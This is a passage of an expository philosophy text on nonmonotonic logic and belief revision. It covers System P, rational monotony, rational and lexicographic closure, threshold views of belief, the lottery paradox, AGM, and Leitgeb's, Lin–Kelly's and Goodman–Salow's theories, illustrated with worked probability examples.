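A third family of logics ranks possible cases by how normal they are. A conclusion follows from a premise if it holds in all the most normal cases in which the premise holds. The possibilities for a bird might be ordered like this:

| Level | Cases |
|---|---|
| 0 (most normal) | Not a penguin, flies |
| 1 | Not a penguin, does not fly; penguin, does not fly |
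| 2 | Penguin, flies |

If the premise is that Tweety is a bird, the most normal case is at level 0, where Tweety flies. If the premise is that Tweety is a penguin, no case at level 0 fits, and the most normal case that does is at level 1, where Tweety does not fly. The premise has changed but the ordering has not, just as the table of Ruth's mornings did not change when she heard about the truck.

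McCarthy's *circumscription* is an early logic of this kind, in which the most normal cases are those with the fewest abnormalities. We write "every bird that is not abnormal in respect 1 flies" and "every penguin that is not abnormal in respect 2 does not fly", and then assume no more abnormality than the facts require. If we know only that Tweety is a bird, no abnormality is required, so we conclude that it flies. If Tweety is a penguin, it must be abnormal in one respect or the other, and no conclusion about flying follows. Adding "all penguins are abnormal in respect 1" lets us conclude that Tweety does not fly, but the person writing the rules has to supply it.

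### The rules of System P

With so many logics available, Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor, in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics*, asked which general rules a good one should obey. Let A ⇝ B mean "if A, then normally B". Their central system, called System P, amounts to six rules:

| Rule | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexivity | A ⇝ A | A premise supports itself |
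| Left logical equivalence | If A and B are logically equivalent and A ⇝ C, then B ⇝ C | The wording of a premise does not matter |
| Right weakening | If B logically implies C and A ⇝ B, then A ⇝ C | Logical consequences of a conclusion are also conclusions |
| And | If A ⇝ B and A ⇝ C, then A ⇝ (B and C) | Conclusions from the same premise can be combined |
| Or | If A ⇝ C and B ⇝ C, then (A or B) ⇝ C | One can reason by cases |
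| Cautious monotony | If A ⇝ B and A ⇝ C, then (A and B) ⇝ C | Learning something one had already concluded removes no conclusion |

Cautious monotony is a restricted form of monotonicity that seems safe. If A was reason enough to expect both B and C, then learning that B is true should not make anyone doubt C. Kraus and colleagues give the example of someone who expects rain tonight and also expects a horse called Fireball to win tomorrow's race. If it does rain tonight, that person should still expect Fireball to win. A further rule, *Cut*, follows from the six: if A ⇝ B and (A and B) ⇝ C, then A ⇝ C. Together, Cut and cautious monotony imply that confirming an expected fact leaves a person's conclusions unchanged.

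All penguins are birds and penguins normally do not fly, so penguin ⇝ bird and penguin ⇝ does not fly. By cautious monotony, (penguin and bird) ⇝ does not fly, without any added priority between the defaults. The rules also imply that birds are normally not penguins. A bird that is a penguin normally does not fly, so by right weakening it is normally either not a penguin or not a flier. The same is trivially true of a bird that is not a penguin. By Or, birds are therefore normally either non-penguins or non-fliers, and since they normally fly, they are normally not penguins.

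System P omits several rules of deductive logic, including transitivity and contraposition. Transitivity would allow the inference from "penguins are birds" and "birds normally fly" to "penguins normally fly". It would also let Ruth infer "if the truck comes, it normally rained" from "if the truck comes, the street is wet" and "if the street is wet, it normally rained". Contraposition is less obviously bad, but it brings back full monotonicity. It turns A ⇝ C into not-C ⇝ not-A. Right weakening then gives not-C ⇝ not-(A and B), and a second use of contraposition gives (A and B) ⇝ C, for any B.

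Default logic violates two rules of System P, one of which is Or. Suppose that penguins normally do not fly, that ostriches normally do not fly, and that Tweety is one or the other. Or lets us conclude that Tweety normally does not fly. In default logic we cannot draw this conclusion, because the penguin default applies only if we know that Tweety is a penguin, the ostrich default applies only if we know that Tweety is an ostrich, and we don't know which Tweety is.

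The failure of cautious monotony is harder to see. Take two defaults: presume that Tweety flies, and if Tweety flies or swims, presume that it does not fly. With no other facts, the first default gives "Tweety flies", from which "Tweety flies or swims" follows. The second default cannot apply, because its justification contradicts the conclusion already drawn, so the only extension is one where Tweety flies. But if a reasoner learns as a fact that Tweety flies or swims, the second default can apply first, which creates another extension where Tweety does not fly. A skeptical reasoner must then give up the conclusion that Tweety flies because of a fact that she had already inferred from it.

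Orderings of cases, by contrast, fit System P exactly. If all the most normal A-cases are also B-cases, then they are also the most normal cases of A and B together, so whatever held in all of them still holds. Kraus and colleagues proved that a set of "if A, then normally B" statements satisfies the six rules if and only if some ordering generates it. The ordering may leave some cases incomparable, but it must meet a condition that rules out endless sequences of ever more normal cases with no most normal one. This condition always holds when there are finitely many cases.

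### Probabilities arbitrarily close to 1

Ernest Adams had arrived at the same rules earlier by way of probability. He read "if A, then normally B" as the claim that P(B | A) is very high, and asked which conclusions one can make as probable as one likes by making the premises probable enough. More exactly, the premises entail A ⇝ B in Adams's sense if, for every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that P(B | A) is at least 1 − ε whenever every premise has a conditional probability of at least 1 − δ. (The conditions A involved must all have probabilities above zero.)

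Cautious monotony passes this test, because of the earlier limit on how far new evidence can lower a probability:

P(not-C | A and B) ≤ P(not-C | A) / P(B | A).

If P(B | A) and P(C | A) are both at least 0.99, then P(not C | A and B) is at most 0.01/0.99, or about 0.0101. The possible error grows only slightly, and it can be made as small as one likes by raising the two probabilities toward 1. The rules And and Or can at most add the errors of their two premises, so two errors of 0.01 give at most 0.02. Full monotonicity fails, because P(flies | bird) can be as close to 1 as one likes while P(flies | penguin) is zero, if penguins are rare enough among birds.

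For any finite set of premises that can all be made nearly certain together, Adams's test and System P give the same conclusions. In *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?*, Lehmann and Magidor give a proof that turns levels of normality into probabilities. Each level's total probability is a small fraction of the previous level's, and is shared equally among its cases. In the table of birds, if that fraction is 1/100, P(flies | bird) is about 0.99 and P(does not fly | penguin) is about 0.98. If it is 1/1,000, they rise to about 0.999 and 0.998. As the fraction shrinks towards zero, the conditional probability of every statement that holds in the ordering approaches 1, while that of every statement that fails stays below some fixed limit less than 1.

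This justifies System P well for near-certainties, but most everyday generalizations are not nearly certain. The proportion of birds that fly, for example, is not infinitely close to 1. When premises have an ordinary high probability, errors can build up. If 100 conclusions each have a probability of 0.99, the And rule lets us infer that all of them are true, yet the probability of that may be zero, since the 100 one-percent chances of error can together cover every possibility. Kraus and colleagues note that Cut and cautious monotony can also fail if "normally" means "with a probability above some fixed number below 1".

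The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the use of extreme probabilities to a physicist's use of frictionless planes. This defence is reasonable for short arguments, because the error bounds show how much probability each step can lose. It is much weaker for a program that draws thousands of conclusions and then uses them all as premises.

The levels can also be matched to probabilities that are not extreme, as long as each possible case is more probable than all the less probable ones put together, as with 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05. For probabilities like these, reading "normally" as "with a probability above one half" satisfies all of System P. Many ordinary situations don't meet this condition. For example, a fair die has six equally probable results, so no result is more probable than the rest combined.

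### The dispute over rational monotony

Cautious monotony protects conclusions only when the new information was expected. *Rational monotony* goes further:

If A ⇝ C, and it is not the case that A ⇝ not-B, then (A and B) ⇝ C.

Under this rule, only information that one had expected to be false can remove a conclusion. Philosophers call the same idea Preservation when they apply it to changes of belief. Kraus and colleagues support the rule with the example of someone who expects a party to be great, but not if Peter comes. They argue that this person must expect Peter to stay away. If Peter had a one in three chance of coming and would spoil the party, the person should not be nearly certain that it will be great.

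Lehmann and Magidor make this argument exact by allowing infinitely small probabilities. Here A ⇝ C means that P(not-C | A) is zero or infinitely small. If A ⇝ C holds and A ⇝ not-B does not, then P(not-C | A) is zero or infinitely small and P(B | A) is neither. P(not-C | A and B) is at most P(not-C | A) divided by P(B | A), and this quotient is also zero or infinitely small. Hence (A and B) ⇝ C.

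In a counterexample that Robert Stalnaker published in 1994, someone believes that Verdi was Italian and that Bizet and Satie were French. She then supposes that Verdi and Bizet were compatriots. She can't tell whether both were French or both were Italian, but she still concludes that Satie was French. On this supposition, Verdi may have been French, so he and Satie may also have been compatriots. Now she also supposes that they were. All three composers then had the same nationality, and it seems that she should no longer be confident that Satie was French. If so, she must withdraw a conclusion after adding information that she had not expected to be false.

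The example depends on how one compares three cases: all three composers are French, all three are Italian, or only Satie is French. Before the last step, she thought that Satie was French, so "all Italian" must be less normal than "only Satie French". She also treated "all French" as a live possibility, neither more nor less normal than "only Satie French". If normality comes in levels, "all French" must then be more normal than "all Italian", and she should go on believing that Satie was French. She can suspend judgment only if "all French" is not comparable with the other two cases.

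Lehmann and Magidor proved that a logic satisfying System P also satisfies rational monotony if and only if some ordering in levels generates it. Whether to accept rational monotony therefore depends on whether one can always compare departures from what is normal. One can do so for near-certainties with definite probabilities, but it doesn't seem irrational for someone with only rough opinions about composers to lack such a comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise concludes from Stalnaker's case that rational monotony is not desirable in every application.

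### Specific, irrelevant and exceptional information

The logics differ most clearly in three situations. The first is a conflict between a general rule and a more specific one. Hempel's preference for statistics about narrower classes corresponds in these logics to the *specificity principle*, under which the more specific rule overrides the general one, as a rule about penguins overrides a rule about birds. System P gives this result for Tweety, but simple default logic and circumscription do not unless priorities are added. Pollock rejected specificity as a general principle but accepted it for a certain class of statistical arguments, in which the figure for the narrower group takes priority.

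System P's weak point is irrelevant information. Suppose Tweety is a green bird. Nothing in the premises connects colour with flight, so we should still conclude that Tweety flies. But System P does not yield this conclusion, because the premises are compatible with an ordering in which green birds are abnormal and do not fly. Requiring the cases to form levels does not help by itself. Lehmann and Magidor proved that the statements true in *all* such orderings that fit the premises are exactly those that System P gives. In some of those orderings birds are normally not green, so rational monotony does not apply.

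Their solution, *rational closure*, picks out one ordering by assuming that every case is as normal as the premises allow. Take the rules that birds fly, that birds have wings, that penguins are birds and that penguins do not fly. A description gets rank 0 if it is consistent with all these rules, read as having no exceptions. "Bird" gets rank 0, but "penguin" does not, because it would imply both flying and not flying. The next step drops the two rules about birds, since "bird" already has a rank, and tests the remaining descriptions against the rules about penguins. "Penguin" is consistent with those, so it gets rank 1. The procedure repeats for any descriptions left over.

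A conclusion follows from a premise if the premise together with the conclusion has a lower rank than the premise together with the conclusion's denial. "Green bird that flies" has rank 0 and "green bird that does not fly" has rank 1, so green birds fly. "Penguin that does not fly" has rank 1 and "penguin that flies" has rank 2, so penguins do not fly.

The presumption that unmentioned connections do not exist can also mislead. Give the same procedure only the rules that the street is wet if the truck comes and that it normally rained if the street is wet. "Truck and rain" has rank 0, while "truck and no rain" has rank 1, so rational closure yields the bad conclusion that if the truck comes, it normally rained. To prevent this, someone must add a rule that it normally did not rain if the street is wet and the truck came. (Judea Pearl used a similar example, with a lawn sprinkler, to argue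 that default reasoning needs information about causes.)

The third situation is the *drowning problem*. Rational closure does not let us infer the true conclusion that penguins have wings from the rule that birds have wings, although one might expect it to. Penguins are exceptional because they do not fly, and this single exception "drowns" every other rule about birds. Once the procedure has dropped those rules, nothing distinguishes penguins with wings from penguins without them, and both get rank 1.

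Daniel Lehmann's *lexicographic closure* solves this by counting broken rules, starting with the most specific. A flightless penguin with wings breaks only the rule that birds fly. A flightless penguin without wings also breaks the rule that birds have wings, so it is less normal, and we can conclude that penguins have wings.

| Logic | A penguin does not fly | A green bird flies | A penguin has wings |
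|---|---|---|---|
| Default logic without priorities | Undecided | Yes | Yes |
| Simple circumscription | Undecided | Yes | Yes |
| System P | Yes | No | No |
| Rational closure | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lexicographic closure | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Lexicographic closure gets all three answers right, but it is not clearly the best logic, because its results depend on how one writes the rules. If one replaces "birds fly" and "birds have wings" with the single rule "birds fly and have wings", a flightless penguin breaks that rule whether or not it has wings, so one can no longer conclude that penguins have wings. Yet the single rule is equivalent to the original pair by the inference rules And and Right Weakening.

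Lexicographic closure can also yield too many conclusions. Suppose that birds normally have strong wing muscles. Since these muscles are useful for flying, learning that a bird is flightless is a reason to doubt that it has them, but lexicographic closure would still yield the conclusion that it does. (Penguins do have strong wing muscles, because they swim with their wings, but we can't infer this from their being flightless birds.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on defeasible reasoning reports a growing consensus that logicians should not try to solve the drowning problem in general. Whether an exception to one rule casts doubt on another depends on causes and explanations, and the form of the rules does not contain that information.

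### Whether these logics have an independent standard of correctness

To choose among these logics by their answers about penguins, we must already know the right answers. In 2002, the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn raised a general form of this objection to Pollock's theory, arguing that Pollock had no standard for his rules apart from intuitions about how a reasonable person would respond to each case. He compared Pollock to C. I. Lewis, who proposed several sets of axioms for the logic of necessity and possibility before anyone had a theory of what such statements mean. Logicians could check whether a set of axioms was correct and complete only after Saul Kripke and others supplied such a theory. The same objection applies to default logic.

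System P has better support. Its rules follow from orderings of cases, from probabilities close to 1, and from Spohn's *ranking functions*, which use whole numbers to measure how surprising a proposition would be. They also follow from at least two other measures of plausibility. Researchers developed several of these accounts independently and for different purposes, so their agreement is evidence that the rules do not just reflect one person's intuitions.

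The best reply on Pollock's behalf is that such standards cover only part of his theory's subject. They determine what follows from a given ordering, set of probabilities or list of rules, but not that a widget's looking red is a reason to think it is red. An ordering gives that result only if it places cases where things are as they look below cases where they are not, and the grounds for placing them that way are the same judgments about reasonable belief that Pollock relied on. Subjective Bayesians face the same question about the grounds for their priors.

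This reply defends Pollock's list of reasons better than it defends his rules for combining them. Those rules need a separate defence, and an independent standard can reveal faults that intuition misses. For example, few people would notice from ordinary cases that default logic can violate cautious monotony. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most studies find that people's reasoning roughly follows the rules of System P, which gives the system some further support. But such studies describe how people reason, which may differ from how they should.

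The families of logics are also less separate than they once seemed. In *Nonmonotonic Logic*, Straßer (2025) groups them by three methods: formal argumentation, accumulating conclusions as long as they remain consistent, and selecting among models. He also demonstrates translations between them. For example, someone can restate a set of defaults as a graph of arguments and use whichever form is easier to work with. Translation does not answer Spohn, because a faithful translation gives the same conclusions as the original, including any mistaken ones.

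## Which beliefs survive when belief rests on high probability

At seven o'clock, Ruth gives rain a probability of 0.9, and she simply believes that it rained. The *threshold view* connects these two attitudes most directly. It holds that a person rationally believes a proposition exactly when its probability on her evidence reaches a fixed threshold below 1. Richard Foley called this the *Lockean thesis*, as Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2025) recount in *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change*. The threshold must be above one half, or a person could rationally believe both a proposition and its negation.

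With a threshold of 0.9, Ruth believes that it rained until she hears about the truck. The threshold view therefore handles the basic case well, but it runs into difficulties when a person holds several beliefs at once.

### The lottery paradox

Suppose that a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets, that exactly one will win, and that the threshold is 0.99. The probability that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999, so Ruth should believe that it will lose. She should believe the same of every other ticket, and also that one of the tickets will win. These beliefs cannot all be true. Raising the threshold does not help, because a large enough lottery creates the same problem for any threshold below 1.

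Henry Kyburg, who devised this *lottery paradox*, concluded that people may believe two things without believing that both are true. That means giving up the And rule of System P for beliefs. David Makinson's *preface paradox* supports the same conclusion. An author believes every statement in her book, but also believes that at least one of them is false, because she knows that long books nearly always contain mistakes. In *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes*, Makinson takes both paradoxes to show that combining conclusions is unreliable in uncertain reasoning, whether or not the reasoning uses numbers.

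Whether to accept a belief might instead depend partly on its value. Hempel proposed in 1962 that scientists should accept a hypothesis when doing so has the highest expected value for science, measured by how much new information the hypothesis would add. He later reported that this rule leads back to the lottery paradox.

Giving up the And rule has odd results even without a lottery. Goodman and Salow's *Belief revision normalized* discusses a case called "Flipping for Heads", where someone will flip a fair coin until it lands heads. With a threshold of 0.99, an observer should believe that the coin will land heads within seven flips (probability 0.992). She should also believe that the first head will not come on the seventh flip (also 0.992). But she should not believe that it will come within six flips (0.984), although this follows from her other two beliefs.

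### Losing a belief by learning something one already believed

Consider a commuter who takes a bus and then a train. Her record covers 100 days:

| | Train on time | Train late |
|---|---|---|
| Bus on time | 80 | 10 |
| Bus late | 10 | 0 |

Suppose a commuter knows that the bus was on time on 90 of the last 100 days, and so was the train. She gives each a probability of 0.9 of being on time today. If belief requires a probability of at least 0.9, she believes that each will be on time. Then the bus arrives on time, as she expected. The train was on time on only 80 of the 90 days when the bus was, so its probability of being on time today falls to 80/90, or about 0.89, and she should stop believing that it will be. The news counts slightly against the train because it excludes the ten days when the bus was late, and the train was on time on all of those.

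This can happen at any threshold below 1. As *Probabilistic consequence relations* (2024) explains, the probability of a conjunction has a lowest possible value:

P(p and q) ≥ P(p) + P(q) − 1.

If p and q each have a probability of exactly t, their conjunction can have a probability as low as 2t − 1, so P(q | p) can be as low as (2t − 1)/t. This is below t whenever t is below 1, because 2t − 1 is less than t² by (1 − t)². Learning p can therefore lower the probability of q below the threshold t, so the threshold view violates cautious monotony, the rule that learning something one already believes should not remove any other belief. Shear and Fitelson (2018) use this bound on P(q | p) in *Two Approaches to Belief Revision* to build counterexamples like the commuter's.

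The change in probability can be tiny. If the threshold is 0.99, expected news can lower the probability of another belief from 0.99 to 0.9899 at the lowest, so the belief is lost only because it started at the threshold.

### Why 0.618 is a special threshold

A more serious possibility is that expected news could turn a belief into its opposite. Suppose that a person believes both p and q, and that learning p makes her believe not-q. Because she believes p, P(p) is at least t, and because she believes q, P(not-q) is at most 1 − t. Hence

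P(not-q | p) = P(p and not-q) / P(p) ≤ P(not-q) / P(p) ≤ (1 − t)/t.

She believes not-q after learning p only if P(not-q | p) is at least t, which requires (1 − t)/t ≥ t, or t² + t ≤ 1. The largest t that satisfies this is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. Above that threshold, learning something she already believed cannot reverse another of her beliefs.

If belief requires a probability of at least 0.6, learning something a person already believed can reverse another of her beliefs. Suppose that over 100 days, the commuter's bus and train were both on time on 20 days, only the bus was on time on 40, and only the train was on time on 40. She believes that each will be on time, since each has a probability of 0.6. When the bus arrives on time, the probability that the train will be late rises from 0.4 to 40/60, or about 0.67, so she now believes that the train will be late.

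The number 0.618 is the inverse of the golden ratio, and Shear and Fitelson call its appearance here mysterious. It gives defenders of the threshold view a reason to set the threshold well above one half. But a threshold above 0.618 only guarantees that a person won't reverse a belief when she learns something she already believed. Evidence she merely had not ruled out can reverse a belief at much higher thresholds, as an example with a deck of cards will show.

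### Which rules of inference hold at a fixed threshold

All six rules of System P hold for probabilities arbitrarily close to 1. James Hawthorne and David Makinson asked which of them survive if "A ⇝ B" means that P(B | A) reaches a fixed threshold. In *The Quantitative/Qualitative Watershed for Rules of Uncertain Inference* (2007), they keep reflexivity, left logical equivalence and right weakening as they are, and replace the other three with weaker versions:

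| Rule of System P | Version that holds at every threshold |
|---|---|
| And | One can combine two conclusions if one of them is certain given the premise |
| Or | One can reason by cases if the cases exclude each other |
| Cautious monotony | If A ⇝ (B and C), then (A and B) ⇝ C |

The weaker version of cautious monotony holds because P(C | A and B) equals P(B and C | A) divided by P(B | A). Since P(B | A) is no greater than 1, P(C | A and B) is at least as high as P(B and C | A). The weaker version does not apply to the commuter's case, because the probability that the bus and train are both on time is only 0.8.

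Reasoning by cases fails when the cases overlap. Suppose 11 students take French, German or both. Nine take both and pass their exams, one takes only French and fails, and one takes only German and fails. Then 90 percent of the students in each class pass, but only 9 of the 11 students, or 82 percent, pass overall. The overall rate is lower because the nine successful students count in both classes. If no student took both languages, the overall rate would be an average of the two classes' rates, so it could not be below 90 percent.

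The And rule is the watershed in the title, because adding it to the weaker rules restores all of System P. For example, if A ⇝ B and A ⇝ C, then And gives A ⇝ (B and C). The weaker version of cautious monotony then gives (A and B) ⇝ C, which is the conclusion the full version draws from the same two premises.

### When threshold beliefs are closed under deduction

For some combinations of probabilities and threshold, a person's threshold beliefs satisfy the And rule. Flaminio and colleagues work out exactly which ones, for a finite number of possibilities that all have probabilities above zero. Threshold beliefs include all their logical consequences if and only if they all follow from a single believed proposition that meets two conditions. It has the lowest probability of any proposition that reaches the threshold, and each possibility it leaves open is more probable than all the excluded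 possibilities put together.

Suppose four possibilities have probabilities 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05. At a threshold of 0.8, the single proposition is that one of the first two possibilities is true. Its probability is 0.85, and each of those two possibilities is more probable than the other two combined (0.15). The person's beliefs are therefore consistent and closed under deduction. At a threshold of 0.9, they are not closed, because she believes that the fourth possibility is false (0.95) and that the third is false (0.9), but not that both are false (0.85). At 0.95 her beliefs are closed again, so raising the threshold can either break closure or restore it.

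If a person's beliefs leave n possibilities open, this condition requires her strongest belief to have a probability above n/(n + 1). With nine open possibilities, that probability must be above 0.9, and with 99, above 0.99. In a lottery with 1,000 equally likely winners, her beliefs are closed only if the threshold is above 0.999, and then she believes only what is certain.

### The AGM theory and its Preservation rule

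Another approach describes changes of belief without probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, belief revision became a subject of its own in the mid-1980s, when two lines of research converged, one of them in computer science. The standard theory, AGM, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents a person's beliefs as a consistent set of sentences that contains all its logical consequences.

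*Belief Revision I* (Huber 2013) explains how belief revision theory handles new information. If the information is compatible with what a person believes, she adds it and draws the logical consequences. If it contradicts her beliefs, she first removes enough of them to make the rest consistent with it. An *entrenchment ordering*, which ranks her beliefs by how reluctant she is to give them up, determines which ones she removes.

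The rule for the easy case includes *Preservation*, the principle that learning something compatible with one's beliefs should remove none of them. Makinson and Gärdenfors showed how to translate between belief revision and nonmonotonic inference, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. In this translation, "A ⇝ B" means "someone who started with these beliefs and learned A would believe B", and Preservation becomes rational monotony.

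The usual argument for Preservation is that people should not change their beliefs more than new information requires. Gärdenfors gave this reason, though Hans Rott has questioned whether AGM rests on it. The rule is right for beliefs with a probability of 1, since conditionalization never lowers that probability.

AGM also makes assumptions about what a person should believe at a single time. Shear and Fitelson imagine someone who believes P and believes Q but does not believe that both are true. If she "learns" a trivial truth, such as "either it is raining or it isn't", the AGM rules require her to believe the conjunction. It would be strange if a triviality gave her a reason to believe anything new. The rules make sense only for people who already believe everything that follows from their beliefs.

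### Whether a compatible discovery can undercut a belief

Ruth's case seems to be a counterexample to Preservation. Of the 40 mornings when the street was wet, it had rained on 36, and the truck had stayed away on 35. At a threshold of 0.9, she believes that it rained (0.9), but not that the truck stayed away (0.875). The neighbour's remark is therefore compatible with what she believes about the truck, yet once she hears it, she should stop believing that it rained.

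A defender of AGM can reply that Ruth's beliefs already committed her to a view about the truck. Rain and the truck had both come on only one of the 40 wet mornings, so she believes that they did not both come today (probability 0.975). Together with her belief that it rained, this implies that the truck stayed away. If she accepts what her beliefs imply, the neighbour's news contradicts something she believes, and Preservation does not apply.

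This reply works well for undercutters that would greatly lower a belief's probability, because a person who is confident in the belief must already think them improbable. The bound from the discussion of reversals implies that news that lowers a belief's probability from 0.9 to 0.2 had a prior probability of at most 0.1/0.8, or 0.125. It is natural to say that the person believed no such news was coming, even if the probability of that belief falls just short of the threshold.

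John Pollock and Anthony Gillies raise a deeper objection in *Belief Revision*. They contrast theories that give abstract principles for changing beliefs, such as AGM, with theories that derive those changes from an account of how people's reasons support their beliefs. In the easy case, AGM uses only the set of beliefs and the new sentence. The set contains "the street is wet" and "it rained", but no record that Ruth believes the second because of the first. If the neighbour's news contradicts one of her beliefs, the entrenchment ordering can give the right answer, but only if it ranks "it rained" low enough. It belongs there because her evidence for rain would be worthless if the truck had come, which is the kind of fact Pollock's theory of defeaters describes.

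Robert Stalnaker's case of the three composers also bears on Preservation, since it was an objection to rational monotony. Goodman and Salow discuss a version of it and doubt that it succeeds, partly because of an observation by Ginger Schultheis. The person in the case gives up her belief that Satie was French when she supposes that he and Verdi were compatriots. On the ordering that yields this result, she would also give it up if she supposed that they were not compatriots. It is hard to see why she should hold the belief now if she would drop it either way.

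### A bag with slightly more red balls than black

Goodman and Salow offer a better counterexample. A bag contains ten balls. It is either unbiased, with five red and five black, or red-biased, with six red and four black. Someone repeatedly draws a ball, notes its colour and puts it back. If the bag is red-biased, enough draws should eventually make it rational for her to believe that it is. If no number of draws could do this, it is hard to see how scientists could learn anything from statistics.

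There must then be a first draw after which the belief is rational, and that ball must have been red. Suppose the next ball is black. She could not have ruled this out, because the red-biased bag yields a black ball 40 percent of the time. But a red ball and a black ball together do not favour the red-biased bag, so her evidence for it is no stronger than it was before the red ball, when the belief was not yet rational. She should therefore suspend judgment again.

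Suppose, for example, that the two kinds of bag are equally likely at first and that the threshold is 0.9. Each red ball multiplies the odds on bias by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and each black ball multiplies them by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. If the first 13 balls are all red, the probability of bias passes the threshold for the first time on the 13th, reaching 0.914. The probability that the next ball is black is then about 0.41, and a black ball would lower the probability of bias to 0.895, below the threshold.

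The defender can't give the same reply here as in Ruth's case, because someone about to draw from the bag shouldn't believe that the ball won't be black, and no combination of their reasonable beliefs implies that it won't. One can save Preservation only by requiring so much evidence for the belief in bias that no later run of black balls could undermine it.

### Three theories that rule out answers to a question

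Several philosophers have tried to connect belief with probability while keeping beliefs consistent and closed under deduction. They start with a question with a set of possible answers, exactly one of which is true. Their theories determine which answers a person may rule out, given the probabilities. She then believes whatever follows from the claim that one of the remaining answers is true. On these theories, a high probability is therefore not enough by itself for belief.

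Hannes Leitgeb's *stability theory* requires a belief to withstand new evidence. A proposition is *stable* if its probability would stay above a threshold of at least one half given any evidence compatible with it. Leitgeb's 2013 *stability rule* requires a person to believe the strongest stable proposition and everything that follows from it (Mierzewski 2025, *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability*). His 2017 *Humean thesis* instead allows her to choose any stable proposition as her strongest belief.

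A proposition is stable if it survives the worst evidence it could face, which leaves open only the least probable answer the person has kept and all the answers she has ruled out. With a threshold of one half, it survives if each answer she has kept is more probable than all the ruled-out answers combined. Flaminio and colleagues found the same condition for closure under deduction. Leitgeb can therefore reconcile closure with the idea that belief is high probability, as long as the threshold suits the probabilities.

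Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly's *tracking theory*, from *Propositional Reasoning that Tracks Probabilistic Reasoning* (2012), compares answers in pairs. A person rules out an answer if some other answer is more than a fixed number of times as probable. She can conditionalize on new evidence and then work out what to believe, or work out what to believe first and then revise those beliefs directly. Lin and Kelly wanted a method of revision that *tracks* conditionalization, meaning that both procedures always give the same beliefs. They showed that, under plausible assumptions, no AGM method does this.

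Jeremy Goodman and Bernhard Salow's *Belief Revision from Probability* (2023) presents a *question-relative theory* that ranks the answers to a question from most to least probable. A person keeps answers from the top of the list until their total probability reaches the threshold, treating equally probable answers alike, and rules out the rest. This makes her beliefs as strong as they can be while ensuring that each of them reaches the threshold. Reaching the threshold is therefore necessary but not sufficient for belief. The method resembles the way statisticians summarize a probability distribution by its most probable region.

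### Flipping for Heads

An observer considers which flip of a fair coin will produce the first head. The probabilities of the answers are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. On Goodman and Salow's theory with a threshold of 0.99, she keeps the first seven answers as possibilities, because the first six have a total probability of only 0.984 and the first seven reach 0.992. She therefore believes that the coin will land heads within seven flips.

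Suppose the first flip lands tails. This was compatible with her beliefs, and the remaining answers now have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, starting from the second flip. She therefore believes that the first head will come by the eighth flip, and gives up her belief that it will come by the seventh. Goodman and Salow accept this violation of Preservation, and they seem right to. The flips are independent, so the observer should expect the same number of further flips as she did at the start.

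The tracking theory gives the same results if the observer rules out an answer only when another is more than 100 times as likely. The first flip is 64 times as likely as the seventh to produce the first head, and 128 times as likely as the eighth. The case also shows why AGM cannot track conditionalization. An AGM reasoner who believes the first head will come on one of flips one to seven, and then sees a tail, would narrow the range to flips two to seven. Someone who conditionalizes before forming a belief would arrive at flips two to eight.

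The stability theory keeps Preservation in this case only by allowing the observer to believe almost nothing. If she believes that the first head will come within seven flips, the least probable answer she keeps has a probability of 1/128, the same as all the answers she excludes combined. Six tails in a row would therefore reduce the probability of her belief to 0.5. The same problem arises for any number of flips, so she cannot even believe that the coin will land heads within a million flips.

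Leitgeb's defender can choose a coarser question, such as whether the coin will land heads within seven flips. "Yes" has a probability of 0.992 and is the only answer she needs to keep. But a first tail lowers that probability to 0.984, and further tails can lower it more without ruling out either answer. The belief counts as stable only because the stability test excludes such evidence.

The other two theories differ when the observer learns something she already believed. Suppose she leaves before the first flip, and someone later tells her that the first head came within seven flips. On the tracking theory, her beliefs stay the same, because the news does not change how the remaining answers compare. On Goodman and Salow's theory, she now believes that the head came within six flips, since its probability has risen from 0.984 to 0.992. She has gained a new belief from news she expected,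 which violates the Cut rule. Goodman and Salow defend this result by distinguishing evidence from belief. She already believed that seven flips would be enough, but she can use this to support further conclusions only once it is part of her evidence.

### Drawing a Card

Goodman and Salow also describe a person holding either a fair deck of 52 different cards or a trick deck of 52 aces of spades. The probability that the deck is fair is 0.9. She draws a card at random, and it is the ace of spades.

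A fair deck produces the ace of spades 1 time in 52, so the probability that the deck was fair and the card would be the ace of spades was 0.9/52, or about 0.017. The probability of the trick deck was 0.1. The probability that the deck is fair is now 0.017/0.117, or about 0.15, and the probability of the trick deck is about 0.85.

Suppose that the question is simply which deck she holds, that the threshold is 0.85, and that the tracking theory's ratio is 5. On all three theories she starts by believing that the deck is fair, and if she applies them again to the new probabilities, she believes that it is the trick deck. Drawing an ace of spades was compatible with her original belief, since fair decks contain one. News that she had not ruled out has therefore reversed a belief, at a threshold far above 0.618. (Leitgeb's own theory covers only evidence that rules out answers to the question,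 so strictly speaking it does not apply to this draw.)

The results change if we also ask which card she will draw. There are then 53 possible answers. The most probable, at 0.1, is that the deck is the trick deck. Each of the other 52 combines the fair deck with a particular card and has a probability of 0.017.

| | Stability | Tracking | Question-relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin, before any flips | No opinion | Heads on flips 1 to 7 | Heads on flips 1 to 7 |
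| Coin, after one tail | No opinion about later flips | Heads on flips 2 to 8 | Heads on flips 2 to 8 |
| Deck only, before the draw | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Deck only, after the ace of spades | Trick | Trick | Trick |
| Deck and card, before the draw | No opinion | Trick | No opinion |

The last row shows the tracking theory's worst fault. The trick deck is 5.8 times as probable as any single card from the fair deck, so she rules out all 52 cards and believes that she is holding the trick deck, which has a probability of only 0.1. With a stricter ratio, the same problem arises in more extreme cases. Goodman and Salow describe a computer that will turn on with probability 0.99999 and then show a random ten-digit number. A blank screen is about 100,000 times as probable as any particular number, so on the tracking theory with a ratio of, say, 1,000, the owner should believe that the computer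 will not turn on.

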